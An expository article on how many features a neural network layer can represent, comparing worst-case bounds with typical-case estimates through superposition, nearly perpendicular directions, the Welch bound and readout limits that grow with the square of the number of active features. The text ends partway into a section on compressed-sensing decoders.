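# Worst-case bounds and typical-case estimates of how much a neural network can represent

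## What it means to ask how much a layer can represent

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list. The numbers are called activations, and the units that produce them are called neurons. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has such a list at every layer. The list has a fixed length d, so it is also a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. Whatever the layer represents about the text must be encoded in these vectors.

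Researchers measure how much a layer represents by counting features, which are properties of the input that the network keeps track of, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should reveal that the text is about tennis, that it names two particular players, that it concerns a championship match in England, and that the victory was decisive. The headline has half a dozen such properties, but the number of possible properties is far larger than the few thousand dimensions of a typical layer.

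Published estimates of how many features one layer can represent range from a handful to more than the number of tokens ever written. Most of this variation comes from differences in the question being asked rather than arithmetic errors. Some estimates apply to every possible input, some apply to a typical input, and some only count directions in the layer's vector space.

### Directions, readouts and interference

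Suppose the network stores each feature i as a direction, a vector aᵢ of length 1. If the m features are present in an input with strengths z₁, …, zₘ, the activation vector is their weighted sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

On any one input most strengths are zero. The number that are not zero, k, is the sparsity of the input.

A neuron in the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. This operation is an inner product, and for two vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. A neuron whose weights are aᵢ therefore computes

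⟨aᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The term zᵢ is the wanted value. The sum after it is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with aᵢ. Features whose directions are perpendicular to aᵢ cause none, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more than d features must use some overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

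Placing three colours in a plane shows what is lost when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). These arrows are 120° apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. For pure red, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Most networks follow the inner product with a nonlinear step, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After that step the readouts are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. With red and green both at full strength, the readouts become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which are the correct colours at half their strength. With all three at full strength, the arrows cancel, so white lands on the same point as black. No method of reading can separate two inputs that share a point. A dark red of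 strength 1/3 also shares a point with a salmon made of full red and two-thirds each of green and blue.

If at most two colours can be active at once, each point of the plane corresponds to only one mixture. The plane can then hold three features instead of two, but mixtures of all three, such as white and salmon, are excluded. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the general pattern as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

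### The toy models of 2022

That trained networks would actually adopt such an arrangement was a conjecture until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks. They generated artificial inputs x in which each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze x into fewer numbers with a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, and then reconstruct it as

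x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix WᵀW contains all the inner products between feature directions, and b is a constant that can cancel weak interference. Training reduced a squared error that was weighted more heavily for some features than others.

The network had five features to store in two dimensions. When features were rarely zero, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

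A smaller case shows why it matters so much that features are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to store two features in one dimension, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. Storing one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing them as +1 and −1 on the same line, with a ReLU to read each side, fails only when both are active and cancel, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 the error is one-fiftieth as large.

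Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between dropping a feature, representing it in a shared dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own. They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that networks store features as directions is an empirical claim called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) says that Elhage and colleagues popularised the name. The idea is older. In word vectors from 2013, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" led to a point near "queen".

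Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version has a good deal of support, though the evidence depends on choosing the right features. Linear readouts trained on a network that had learned the board game Othello predicted whether a disc was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When they instead predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

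Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs a plane, so the strong version's one direction per feature is too simple. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-models paper, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the property worth defending is that features add together and scale with intensity, whether or not each is one-dimensional. Capacity arguments mostly still hold under this weaker claim, since one can count nearly perpendicular planes much like nearly perpendicular lines.

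For capacity a different distinction does more work. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims:

- Linear representation: the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = Σ zᵢaᵢ.
- Linear accessibility: for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with h equals zᵢ to within a fixed error, for every input in a stated set.

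A feature's probe can point in a different direction from the feature itself. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction still recovers "cat" perfectly. Interference comes from overlap between one feature's probe and the directions of the other features.

Linear representation does not guarantee accessibility, which Elhage and colleagues had treated as one of its benefits. The two features stored as +1 and −1 on a line are represented linearly, yet Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. With the ReLU added, the fraction explained is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% at p = 0.01.

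### Four meanings of capacity

A single example keeps the numbers comparable: a layer with d = 4,096 dimensions and m = one million features, or 244 features per dimension. The width is that of the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as listed in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The million comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studied a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose width is not public. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One of its dictionaries had 1,048,576 entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. *Qwen-Scope* allows 50 or 100 active entries per token.

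These are settings and outputs of a measuring tool, so they may not match the features the model has. A million may well be too low. Olah pointed out that a dictionary of 13 million features contained some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners. He inferred that at least a hundred times more features remained to be found.

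Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that the literature calls capacity. Four questions cover most of the disagreement about a layer like this one.

*How many directions fit?* The question here is how many directions a d-dimensional space can hold if no pair may overlap by more than a chosen tolerance ε. The answer depends only on geometry, not on the inputs or how they are read out. It is usually derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their distances, and the resulting counts grow exponentially with d. But low overlap between pairs does not guarantee that different sums stay distinct. The three colour directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they sum to zero, so white coincides with black.

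*How many features can be active at once?* The answer is a limit on k, not on m. A layer might have room for a million features but become unreadable when 500 of them are active together. In the colour example, m is 3 and the limit on k is 2.

*How many features can the next layer read?* The answer depends on how the features are read, as the example of two features on a line shows. A search for the sparsest explanation of h can recover features that a single inner product cannot, but a neuron can compute only an inner product followed by a nonlinear step. The next layer also has only one probe per neuron, as Garg and colleagues note, so a layer of 4,096 neurons cannot extract a million features one by one, even if each is accessible.

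*How many features can the network compute?* Storing the features "is in French" and "mentions a dog" does not give the network the feature "is in French and mentions a dog". Some layer has to compute the combination, and a million features have about 500 billion pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of features in superposition, so some computation of this kind is possible. But the weights now limit the network as well as the layer's width, because they have to specify which combinations to compute.

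### Every, most and on average

Each of these questions can have very different answers depending on whether we want a worst-case bound or a typical-case estimate. A worst-case bound holds for every case, including the least favourable. A typical-case estimate holds for most cases, or on average, so it needs an assumption about how often each case occurs. The choice arises separately for pairs of directions, for inputs and for features.

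If one in a million pairs of features overlaps badly, the million-feature layer has about 500,000 bad pairs, which is about one bad partner per feature on average, and it does not meet the requirement that every pair be well separated. An input with 100 active features contains 4,950 active pairs, so if features were active independently, a bad pair would turn up on roughly one input in 200. Real features are not independent; those for tennis and Wimbledon, for example, tend to be active together. The true rate therefore depends on how often the features in bad pairs are active together.

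The gap is even wider for inputs. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features from a million, and a guarantee for every input must cover all of them, though almost none will ever occur in text. In the model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, the active features can be identified correctly for all inputs when their number, k, is on the order of √d, and for almost all inputs when k is on the order of d, leaving out constants and logarithms. For d = 4,096, √d is 64, so accepting failure on a small fraction of inputs could allow up to 64 times as many active features.

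Averaging over features can hide another kind of failure, since a layer that reads half of its features perfectly and the rest not at all still has a respectable average. The training objective of the toy models averages over both inputs and features, which is why dropping three features out of five could count as a good solution. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt is stricter because it requires every feature to pass, but it still averages each feature's error over inputs. Linear accessibility, as Garg and colleagues define it, requires every feature to pass on every input in the set, without any averaging.

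### Existence guarantees and impossibility bounds

Proofs about capacity can also bound it from below or from above. An existence guarantee is a lower bound. It shows that a layer can represent at least a certain number of features, usually by constructing an arrangement of them or showing that a random one works. A better arrangement may exist, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many features the layer can represent. It also doesn't predict what a trained network will represent because, as Shi and colleagues stress, training isn't guaranteed to find the arrangement.

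An impossibility bound shows that no arrangement can exceed some number, which may be far from what a network achieves. For example, a layer of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states, enough to encode 65,536 bits. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,470 bits, so this limit is too loose to rule out anything of interest. An impossibility bound also holds only under its conditions, so one that assumes the network must be correct on every input doesn't limit a network that fails on a few.

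The terms "upper bound" and "lower bound" are easy to misread here because Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a given number of features requires. Their upper bound guarantees that a layer with that many dimensions can represent the features, and their lower bound shows that a layer with fewer dimensions cannot. The two bounds nearly meet, so the theory comes close to determining how fast the required number of dimensions grows when linear readout must work on every sparse input. The rate may be different for typical inputs.

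## The view that nearly perpendicular directions set the limit

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, which is the usual reason for thinking a network has plenty of space for its features. In 4,096 dimensions, at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions fit if every pair may overlap by up to 0.2, or about 12° from perpendicular.

There is a strong case that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Random directions work without any design, and doubling the width squares the guaranteed number of nearly perpendicular directions. Small overlaps also do little harm when only one feature is active. That feature's readout is 1 and every other readout is at most 0.2, so a neuron can set the others to zero by subtracting 0.2 before its ReLU. On this view, a network has far more directions available than features worth representing.

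Elhage and colleagues made the point in one sentence, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Simon Says' *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025), a blog post, traces a later machine-learning paper's claim of "exp(n)" directions back to that sentence. The conclusion is correct, but the lemma states something different, and using it to count directions gives very poor estimates.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

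The lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984, is about compressing points that one already has. Take any m points, in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then there is a map f into d dimensions, with d at most a constant times (ln m)/ε², such that every two of the points x and y satisfy

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The required d depends on the number of points but not on their original dimension. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 greyscale images with a million pixels each. With ε = 0.1 and a constant of 8, about 7,000 dimensions are enough for these images, and about 13,000 are enough for ten million images. The constants in the sources Luisto lists range from 8 to 200.

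To get nearly perpendicular directions out of the lemma, start with m exactly perpendicular unit vectors in m dimensions, add the origin, and map all m + 1 points into d dimensions. The inner product of two vectors follows from their lengths and the distance between them:

⟨a, b⟩ = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖²)/2

The map nearly preserves all three quantities on the right, so the inner product stays near zero, but the three errors can add up. After rescaling the vectors to length 1, Luisto finds that the overlap can reach 2ε/(1 − ε), so the lemma's ε has to be about half the largest acceptable overlap. For an overlap of about 1/3 in 768 dimensions, the lemma guarantees 13 directions, although 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist. For an overlap of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees two.

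The result is so weak because the lemma has to preserve the distances within any set of points, whereas counting directions requires only one good set. Another blog post, Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, draws this distinction and then proves the claim about directions without the lemma.

### A direct count with random directions

The direct proof sets each coordinate of each vector to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip, so every vector has length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is

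⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_d)/d

where each Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is zero and its typical size is 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

Overlaps much larger than that are very rare. For any λ > 0,

Pr(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ > ε) ≤ exp(−λdε) · ((e^λ + e^−λ)/2)^d ≤ exp(d(λ²/2 − λε))

The first step applies Markov's inequality to exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Z_d)). By this inequality, the probability that a positive random quantity exceeds a threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold. The second step holds because (e^λ + e^−λ)/2 never exceeds exp(λ²/2). Setting λ = ε gives the smallest bound, exp(−dε²/2). Overlaps below −ε are just as rare, so the probability that a given pair is bad in either direction is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2).

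A set of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair is bad can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs, a step that mathematicians call a union bound. That sum is m(m − 1)·exp(−dε²/2), which is less than 1 as long as m is at most exp(dε²/4). A random draw then has some chance of producing no bad pair at all, so a set without bad pairs must exist. The largest possible set therefore has at least about

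m = exp(dε²/4)

directions. In 4,096 dimensions with ε = 0.1, a pair is bad with probability at most about one in 390 million, and 28,000 directions have about that many pairs.

The count is extremely sensitive to the tolerance because ε is squared inside an exponential. For d = 4,096 it is about 13 at ε = 0.05, 28,000 at ε = 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. Each figure is the number of directions this proof guarantees, not an estimate of the maximum. Since 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions satisfy any tolerance, the proof improves on them only once ε reaches about 0.09. In lecture notes that contain the same proof, *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction*, Oveis Gharan (2019) derives e^(d/10,000) directions with angles between 85° and 95°, which grows exponentially with d but is only 1.5 for d = 4,096.

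For the layer with a million features, the formula guarantees that some set of directions has no overlap above 0.116. If the limit is raised slightly, to 0.146, almost any random set meets it. This higher limit follows from the condition d ≥ 6·ln(2m)/ε² in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026), under which a random draw fails with probability at most 1/(8m), or one in eight million for this layer.

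A popular version of the argument is that billions of concepts fit into the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. As a claim about directions, this is right for a tolerance of about 0.08, where the formula guarantees a billion of them. The formula guarantees 22 trillion at 0.1 but only about 2,200 at 0.05, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so such claims mean little unless they include the tolerance.

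### Ceilings on the number of directions

All of these figures are existence guarantees. The simplest impossibility bound is the Welch bound of 1974, which limits how small the largest overlap can be:

ε² ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1))

*Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank* (Alon, 2009) gives a short proof. The inner products between all pairs of the m directions form an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squares of all the matrix's entries have the same sum. The diagonal contributes only m to it, so if m is larger than d, the off-diagonal entries cannot all be tiny.

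The Welch bound rules out exponential capacity at very small tolerances. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 6,936 directions can have all their overlaps within 0.01. This upper limit rises steeply as the tolerance ε approaches 1/√d, which is 1/64 here. At or above that value, this form of the bound no longer limits the number of directions. Among a million directions, at least one pair must have an overlap of at least 0.0156.

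To get ceilings at larger tolerances, one can raise every entry of the matrix to a power r before applying the same argument. The diagonal entries stay at 1 while the overlaps shrink from ε to εʳ. The price is that the matrix can now have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are ways to choose r items from d kinds with repetition. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the best choice is r = 26, which gives a ceiling of about 4 × 10⁶⁷ directions. Alon uses this method to prove that, for some constant c,

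d ≥ c · (ln m)/(ε² ln(1/ε))

for tolerances between 1/√m and 1/2. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) turns the inequality around to get a ceiling on m that is exponential in dε²·ln(1/ε). The guarantee from random directions is exponential in dε², so the exponents differ by a factor of ln(1/ε) and a constant.

Alon described the main open problem as whether this logarithm can be removed when m is large enough compared with 1/ε. It cannot be removed in every case, because the bound would be false without it at ε = 1/√m. The same gap appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, which are sets of bit strings that differ from one another in many places. Replacing the bits with +1 and −1 turns two strings that differ in about half their places into two nearly perpendicular vectors. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound is the classical guarantee that such codes exist. *Explicit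 Almost-Optimal ε-Balanced Codes via Free Expander Walks* (January 2026) still described this bound as tight only up to a factor of log(1/ε).

Recent work has increased the guaranteed number of codewords without changing its exponent. *Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear Codes and Quantum Codes* (2026) increases the number by a factor on the order of √n for strings of length n, and *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) raises that factor to the order of n. Even a factor of a few thousand is small compared with the gap between the guaranteed number and the upper bound, which can be dozens of orders of magnitude.

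Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, removed the logarithm for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma itself. They proved that some sets of m points need at least a constant times ln(ε²m)/ε² dimensions to keep every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε, even when the map is nonlinear. Their first proof required ε not to be too small, and they report that Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag later lifted this restriction.

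This theorem bounds the number of dimensions needed to preserve distances, not the number of nearly perpendicular directions. Earlier proofs used nearly perpendicular sets as their hard case and fell short by a factor of ln(1/ε). Larsen and Nelson point out that such sets could not have given the full result, because at very small ε some of them fit into fewer dimensions than the lemma provides. Their hard case consists of perpendicular unit vectors together with sums of about 1/(256ε²) of them, scaled to length 1. A map that preserves the distances also preserves the information about which vectors went into each sum, and a space with too few dimensions cannot represent all the possible collections of sums distinctly. An activation vector is also a sum of feature directions, so preserving the distances between activations can take more dimensions than keeping the features themselves nearly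 perpendicular.

### Whether arranged directions beat random ones

Training can move a network's directions from their random starting positions, but one argument suggests that there is almost nothing to gain from this. The points on the sphere whose overlap with a given direction exceeds ε form two opposite caps. If m such pairs of caps had just enough total area to cover the sphere once, ε would be about √(2·ln(m)/d), or 0.082 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. In a random set of that size, a direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.08 on average, which is close enough to 0.082 to make random placement look optimal.

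But the caps can overlap, as long as neither direction lies inside the other's caps. Only caps with half the angle must be disjoint. Using these smaller caps, Luisto calculates from the sphere's area an upper bound of about 10⁷¹¹ directions in 4,096 dimensions at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0, the same method gives a bound of 10⁶¹⁸, although the true maximum is 4,096. So we cannot determine from area alone whether a better arrangement exists.

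Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, searched numerically for better arrangements. Guha started with random unit vectors and adjusted them for 5,000 steps to reduce the sum of all overlaps, each raised to a power between 40 and 60. At such high powers the largest overlaps dominate the sum, so the procedure mainly pushes apart the pairs that overlap most. Guha ran it in 32 to 4,096 dimensions with 2,000 to 32,000 vectors and recorded the largest remaining overlap.

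The random sets closely followed the expected formula, m = exp(dε²/C), with C about 3.03 when Guha kept the best of 1,000 draws. The optimised sets did not follow it at all. Even with the best value of C, predictions of ε were off by an average of 975%. Replacing ln m with ln(m/d) reduced the average error to 7.9% and gave

m = d · exp(dε²/1.293)

The factor d in front removes the absurdity of the random count, since the formula now gives d directions at ε = 0.

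For 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.09 when the directions are random and about 0.025 when they are optimised, according to Guha's fit. The Welch bound is 0.015, so optimisation removes most of the overlap above this bound. In a separate experiment, Luisto treated the vectors and their opposites as points that repel one another. With 8,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the largest overlap was 0.071, compared with about 0.17 for random vectors. Guha's fit gives 0.051 here, so Luisto's procedure probably did not find the best arrangement.

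Guha describes the fitted formula as an upper bound on capacity. An optimisation run can only show that an arrangement exists, however, and better ones do exist. Larsen and Nelson and Longest path search both mention sets based on Reed–Solomon codes, which are error-correcting codes made from polynomials. The construction is easy to carry out for 4,096 dimensions because 4,096 is 64 × 64:

- Take 64 symbols with rules for adding and multiplying them that work like ordinary arithmetic (a finite field). Consider all polynomials of degree at most 3 with these symbols as coefficients. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million.
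- Divide the 4,096 coordinates into 64 blocks of 64, one block for each symbol at which a polynomial can be evaluated.
- Turn each polynomial into a vector by putting 1/8 in one place in every block, the place that corresponds to the polynomial's value there, and 0 everywhere else. The vector has 64 entries of 1/8, so its length is 1.
- Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 take the same value at no more than 3 of the 64 symbols. Each agreement adds 1/64 to the inner product, so no two vectors overlap by more than 3/64, or 0.047.

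At that tolerance, Guha's fit gives 4.3 million directions, about a quarter of the number in this set, and the random argument guarantees nine directions. A million features in a layer can therefore be arranged with no overlap above 0.047, whereas the worst pair in a random set of that size would overlap by about 0.11.

Structured constructions do not do better than random ones at every tolerance. Random candidates do much better when they are picked one at a time and rejected if they overlap too much with the directions already chosen. *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) applies this rule to all the sign vectors in a fixed order and obtains the same exp(dε²/4) directions without randomness. The tail bound supports twice that exponent, because a new candidate only has to avoid large overlaps with the m directions already in the set, whereas a single draw requires all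 m(m − 1)/2 pairs to have small overlaps. The process can therefore continue until the set has at least exp(dε²/2)/2 directions.

The table gives the number of directions that each method guarantees in 4,096 dimensions. For the polynomials, it uses the highest degree that keeps the overlaps within the tolerance.

| Largest overlap allowed | Random, all drawn at once | Chosen one at a time | Polynomial construction |
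|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10³⁵ | 3.0 × 10²³ |

At ε = 0.05, the polynomials give about 200,000 times as many directions as choosing one at a time, but at 0.2 they give far fewer. Arrangement therefore helps most for sets of thousands to billions of directions, the range that matters for a layer like this one. For exponentially large sets, careful selection from random candidates is hard to beat with any known construction. Extrapolating Guha's formula from runs with at most 32,000 vectors gives about 4 × 10⁵⁸ directions at ε = 0.2, but no proof or experiment supports that figure.

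Random directions also come close to minimising the average overlap, even for small sets. The proof of the Welch bound adds up the squares of all the overlaps, so it gives a lower bound on their average as well as their maximum. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least 0.01559, and random directions achieve 0.01563. A better arrangement can eliminate the rare pairs with large overlaps but leaves the average almost unchanged. Minimising the average can also leave those pairs in place, as Luisto notes happened in a demonstration by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown.

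The estimated number of available directions in a real model depends heavily on the formula used. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, Guha takes a tolerance of 0.0645 from the overlaps between the model's token vectors. The estimate is 8 with a standard constant for the lemma, 277 with the constant fitted to random vectors, and 40 million with a more flexible version of the formula for optimised vectors. Guha cautions that such a figure "bounds geometric possibility, not realized usage", and considers it more useful for comparing models than as an absolute number.

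### The number of active features

None of these counts involves k, the number of active features, which *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) treats as a separate quantity. But interference depends on k. If 100 of the million features are active at full strength and overlaps can be as large as 0.116, then when one of them is read, the other 99 could cause interference more than 11 times as large as its value. With random directions, most of that interference would usually cancel.

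The polynomial vectors show that the largest overlap can be misleading. Their largest overlap is 0.047, less than half that of a random set. But none of their overlaps is negative, and the average is 1/64, so interference from different features adds up instead of cancelling. When 100 features are active, the readout of one should be 1, but the other 99 add about 1.5 on average. Removing the component that all the vectors share could correct for this, but the need for a correction isn't apparent from the largest overlap alone.

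## The view that every possible input must be read correctly

The strictest way to guard against interference is to count a feature as stored only if the next layer can read it on every input with at most k active features. The main attraction of this standard is that it needs no assumption about which inputs occur. A network's weights stay the same after training, and nobody can list the combinations of features that future text will contain. A guarantee would still hold for unfamiliar topics, and even for inputs chosen to cause an error.

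### How small overlaps add up

Suppose no overlap exceeds μ in size and every feature's strength lies between −1 and 1. When a neuron reads one feature, each other active feature shifts the result by at most μ, so k active features can shift it by at most kμ. To keep the error below ε on every input, it is enough that

μ < ε/k

Random directions can meet this limit once d reaches about 4(ln m)/μ², so about

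d = 4k² ln(m)/ε²

dimensions are enough. The k² appears because halving the permitted overlap takes four times as many dimensions.

If each feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1), an error below 1/2 lets a neuron tell the two cases apart with a threshold halfway between them. Setting ε = 1/2 and solving for k gives

k ≈ √(d/(16 ln m))

For 4,096 dimensions and a million features this is 4.3, so the guarantee covers only four active features. The largest overlap in such a set is 0.116. Four overlaps of that size add up to 0.46, but five add up to 0.58.

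The number of features falls very quickly as k rises. With the same tolerance, 4,096 dimensions are guaranteed to represent 6 × 10²⁷ features correctly if two may be active at once, nine million if four may be, and 28,000 if five may be. At six, the formula gives about 1,200, fewer than the 4,096 that could be represented by giving each feature its own dimension. A sparse autoencoder might find 100 active features on one token. To guarantee that this many are read correctly, a layer would need 2.2 million dimensions by this method, more than twice its number of features.

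The polynomial construction for this layer allows ten active features rather than four, because no overlap exceeds 3/64. Removing the component that all its vectors share lowers the largest overlap to 2/63, which allows fifteen. Shi and colleagues point out that the condition on μ is sufficient but not necessary, so some other linear method may still be able to read a layer that fails it. Showing that k² is unavoidable requires a proof that covers every arrangement.

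### Why the number of dimensions must grow with k²

Garg and colleagues presented such a proof at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. They consider the smallest d for which some set of feature directions and some set of probes can read every input with at most k active features to within ε. They prove that this d is

- at most a constant times k² ln m, and
- at least a constant times (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k),

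where the constants depend on ε. The lower bound holds when ε exceeds √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which for a million features and ε = 1/2 means up to 36 active features. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d. The theorem therefore agrees with the exponential counts of nearly perpendicular directions, but it puts a price on having many features active together.

The argument about kμ above gives the upper bound. The lower bound is harder because a feature's probe need not point in the same direction as the feature. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example that starts with nearly perpendicular directions, adds one long vector to all the feature directions, and adds a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. The features then point in almost the same direction as each other, and the probes also nearly align with each other, but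 each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature. With enough dimensions, every readout is still accurate. Large overlaps between feature directions therefore do not prove that features are unreadable. Such examples are impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small.

The proof works with the inner products between probes and features instead. Put them in an m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, since each probe has to respond correctly when its own feature is the only one active. The matrix has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are independent. Say that feature j disturbs probe i if their entry is larger than ε/k in size. If d is too small, three steps lead to a contradiction:

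1. *Rank bound.* Alon's theorem on nearly diagonal matrices implies that r features can avoid disturbing one another's probes only if d is at least on the order of k² ln(r)/ln(k). If d is smaller, every group of r features contains a disturbing pair.
2. *Turán's theorem.* Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between the two members of each disturbing pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of r points contains at least one. For r = m/(4k + 1), the minimum is 2km. There are m probes, so at least one of them is disturbed by 2k or more features.
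3. *Pigeonhole principle.* Each of those 2k features pushes the readout either up or down, so at least k of them push it the same way. Activate exactly those k at full strength and leave the probe's own feature off. The readout should be 0, but its error exceeds ε.

With a million features and k = 4, the groups in the second step have about 59,000 members and the graph has at least eight million lines. Some probe therefore has eight disturbing features, four of which push in the same direction. Applying the rank bound only once, to the whole matrix, would establish just one disturbing pair and lose the dependence on k.

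### Binary features and thresholds

A real neuron also has a bias and a nonlinear step, and it may only have to detect whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still grows at the same rate under these conditions. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two readouts, so if the neuron's output separates inputs that contain the feature from those that do not, a threshold on the linear readout also separates them. The same three steps then apply, with 1/k in place of ε/k.

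For binary features that are read with their own directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact test. The sum of a feature's k largest positive overlaps is the highest its readout can be when the feature is absent. The sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps is the furthest its readout can fall when the feature is present. Suitable biases exist if and only if these two sums add up to less than 1 for every feature. This test is easy to run on a given set of directions, whereas the corresponding condition in compressed sensing is hard to verify.

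The polynomial vectors do well on this test because none of their overlaps is negative. The total for each feature is at most 3k/64, so the layer can read any 21 active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also analyse equiangular tight frames, which are sets of directions in which every overlap has the same size and equals the Welch bound. Such a frame would allow 32 active features, but none exists with exactly a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, because the reciprocal of the overlap would be 64.1 and it has to be an odd integer.

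The reasoning behind the Welch bound also gives a ceiling for this layer, whatever directions, probes and thresholds it uses:

- Scale the probes so that the diagonal entries of the matrix are exactly 1. Its rank is at most d, so the squares of its entries add up to at least m²/d. In at least one row, the squares of the off-diagonal entries must therefore total 243 or more.
- If any k features may be active, the k − 1 largest off-diagonal entries in that row must add up to less than 1 in size. Their squares then total less than 1, and every other off-diagonal entry is smaller than 1/(k − 1).
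- Together these conditions require 243 < 1 + m/(k − 1)², which fails once k exceeds 65.

The largest number of active binary features that can always be read correctly from the layer is therefore between 21 and 65. By the same inequality, a layer with a million features needs at least 9,600 dimensions to guarantee a correct reading when 100 are active.

### Decoders that search for an explanation

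These limits come from both the method of reading and the requirement that every input be read correctly. Compressed sensing also offers a guarantee for every input, but its decoder is nonlinear. Given the activation vector h, a decoder called basis pursuit finds the set of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that could have produced h. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features, using on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions.

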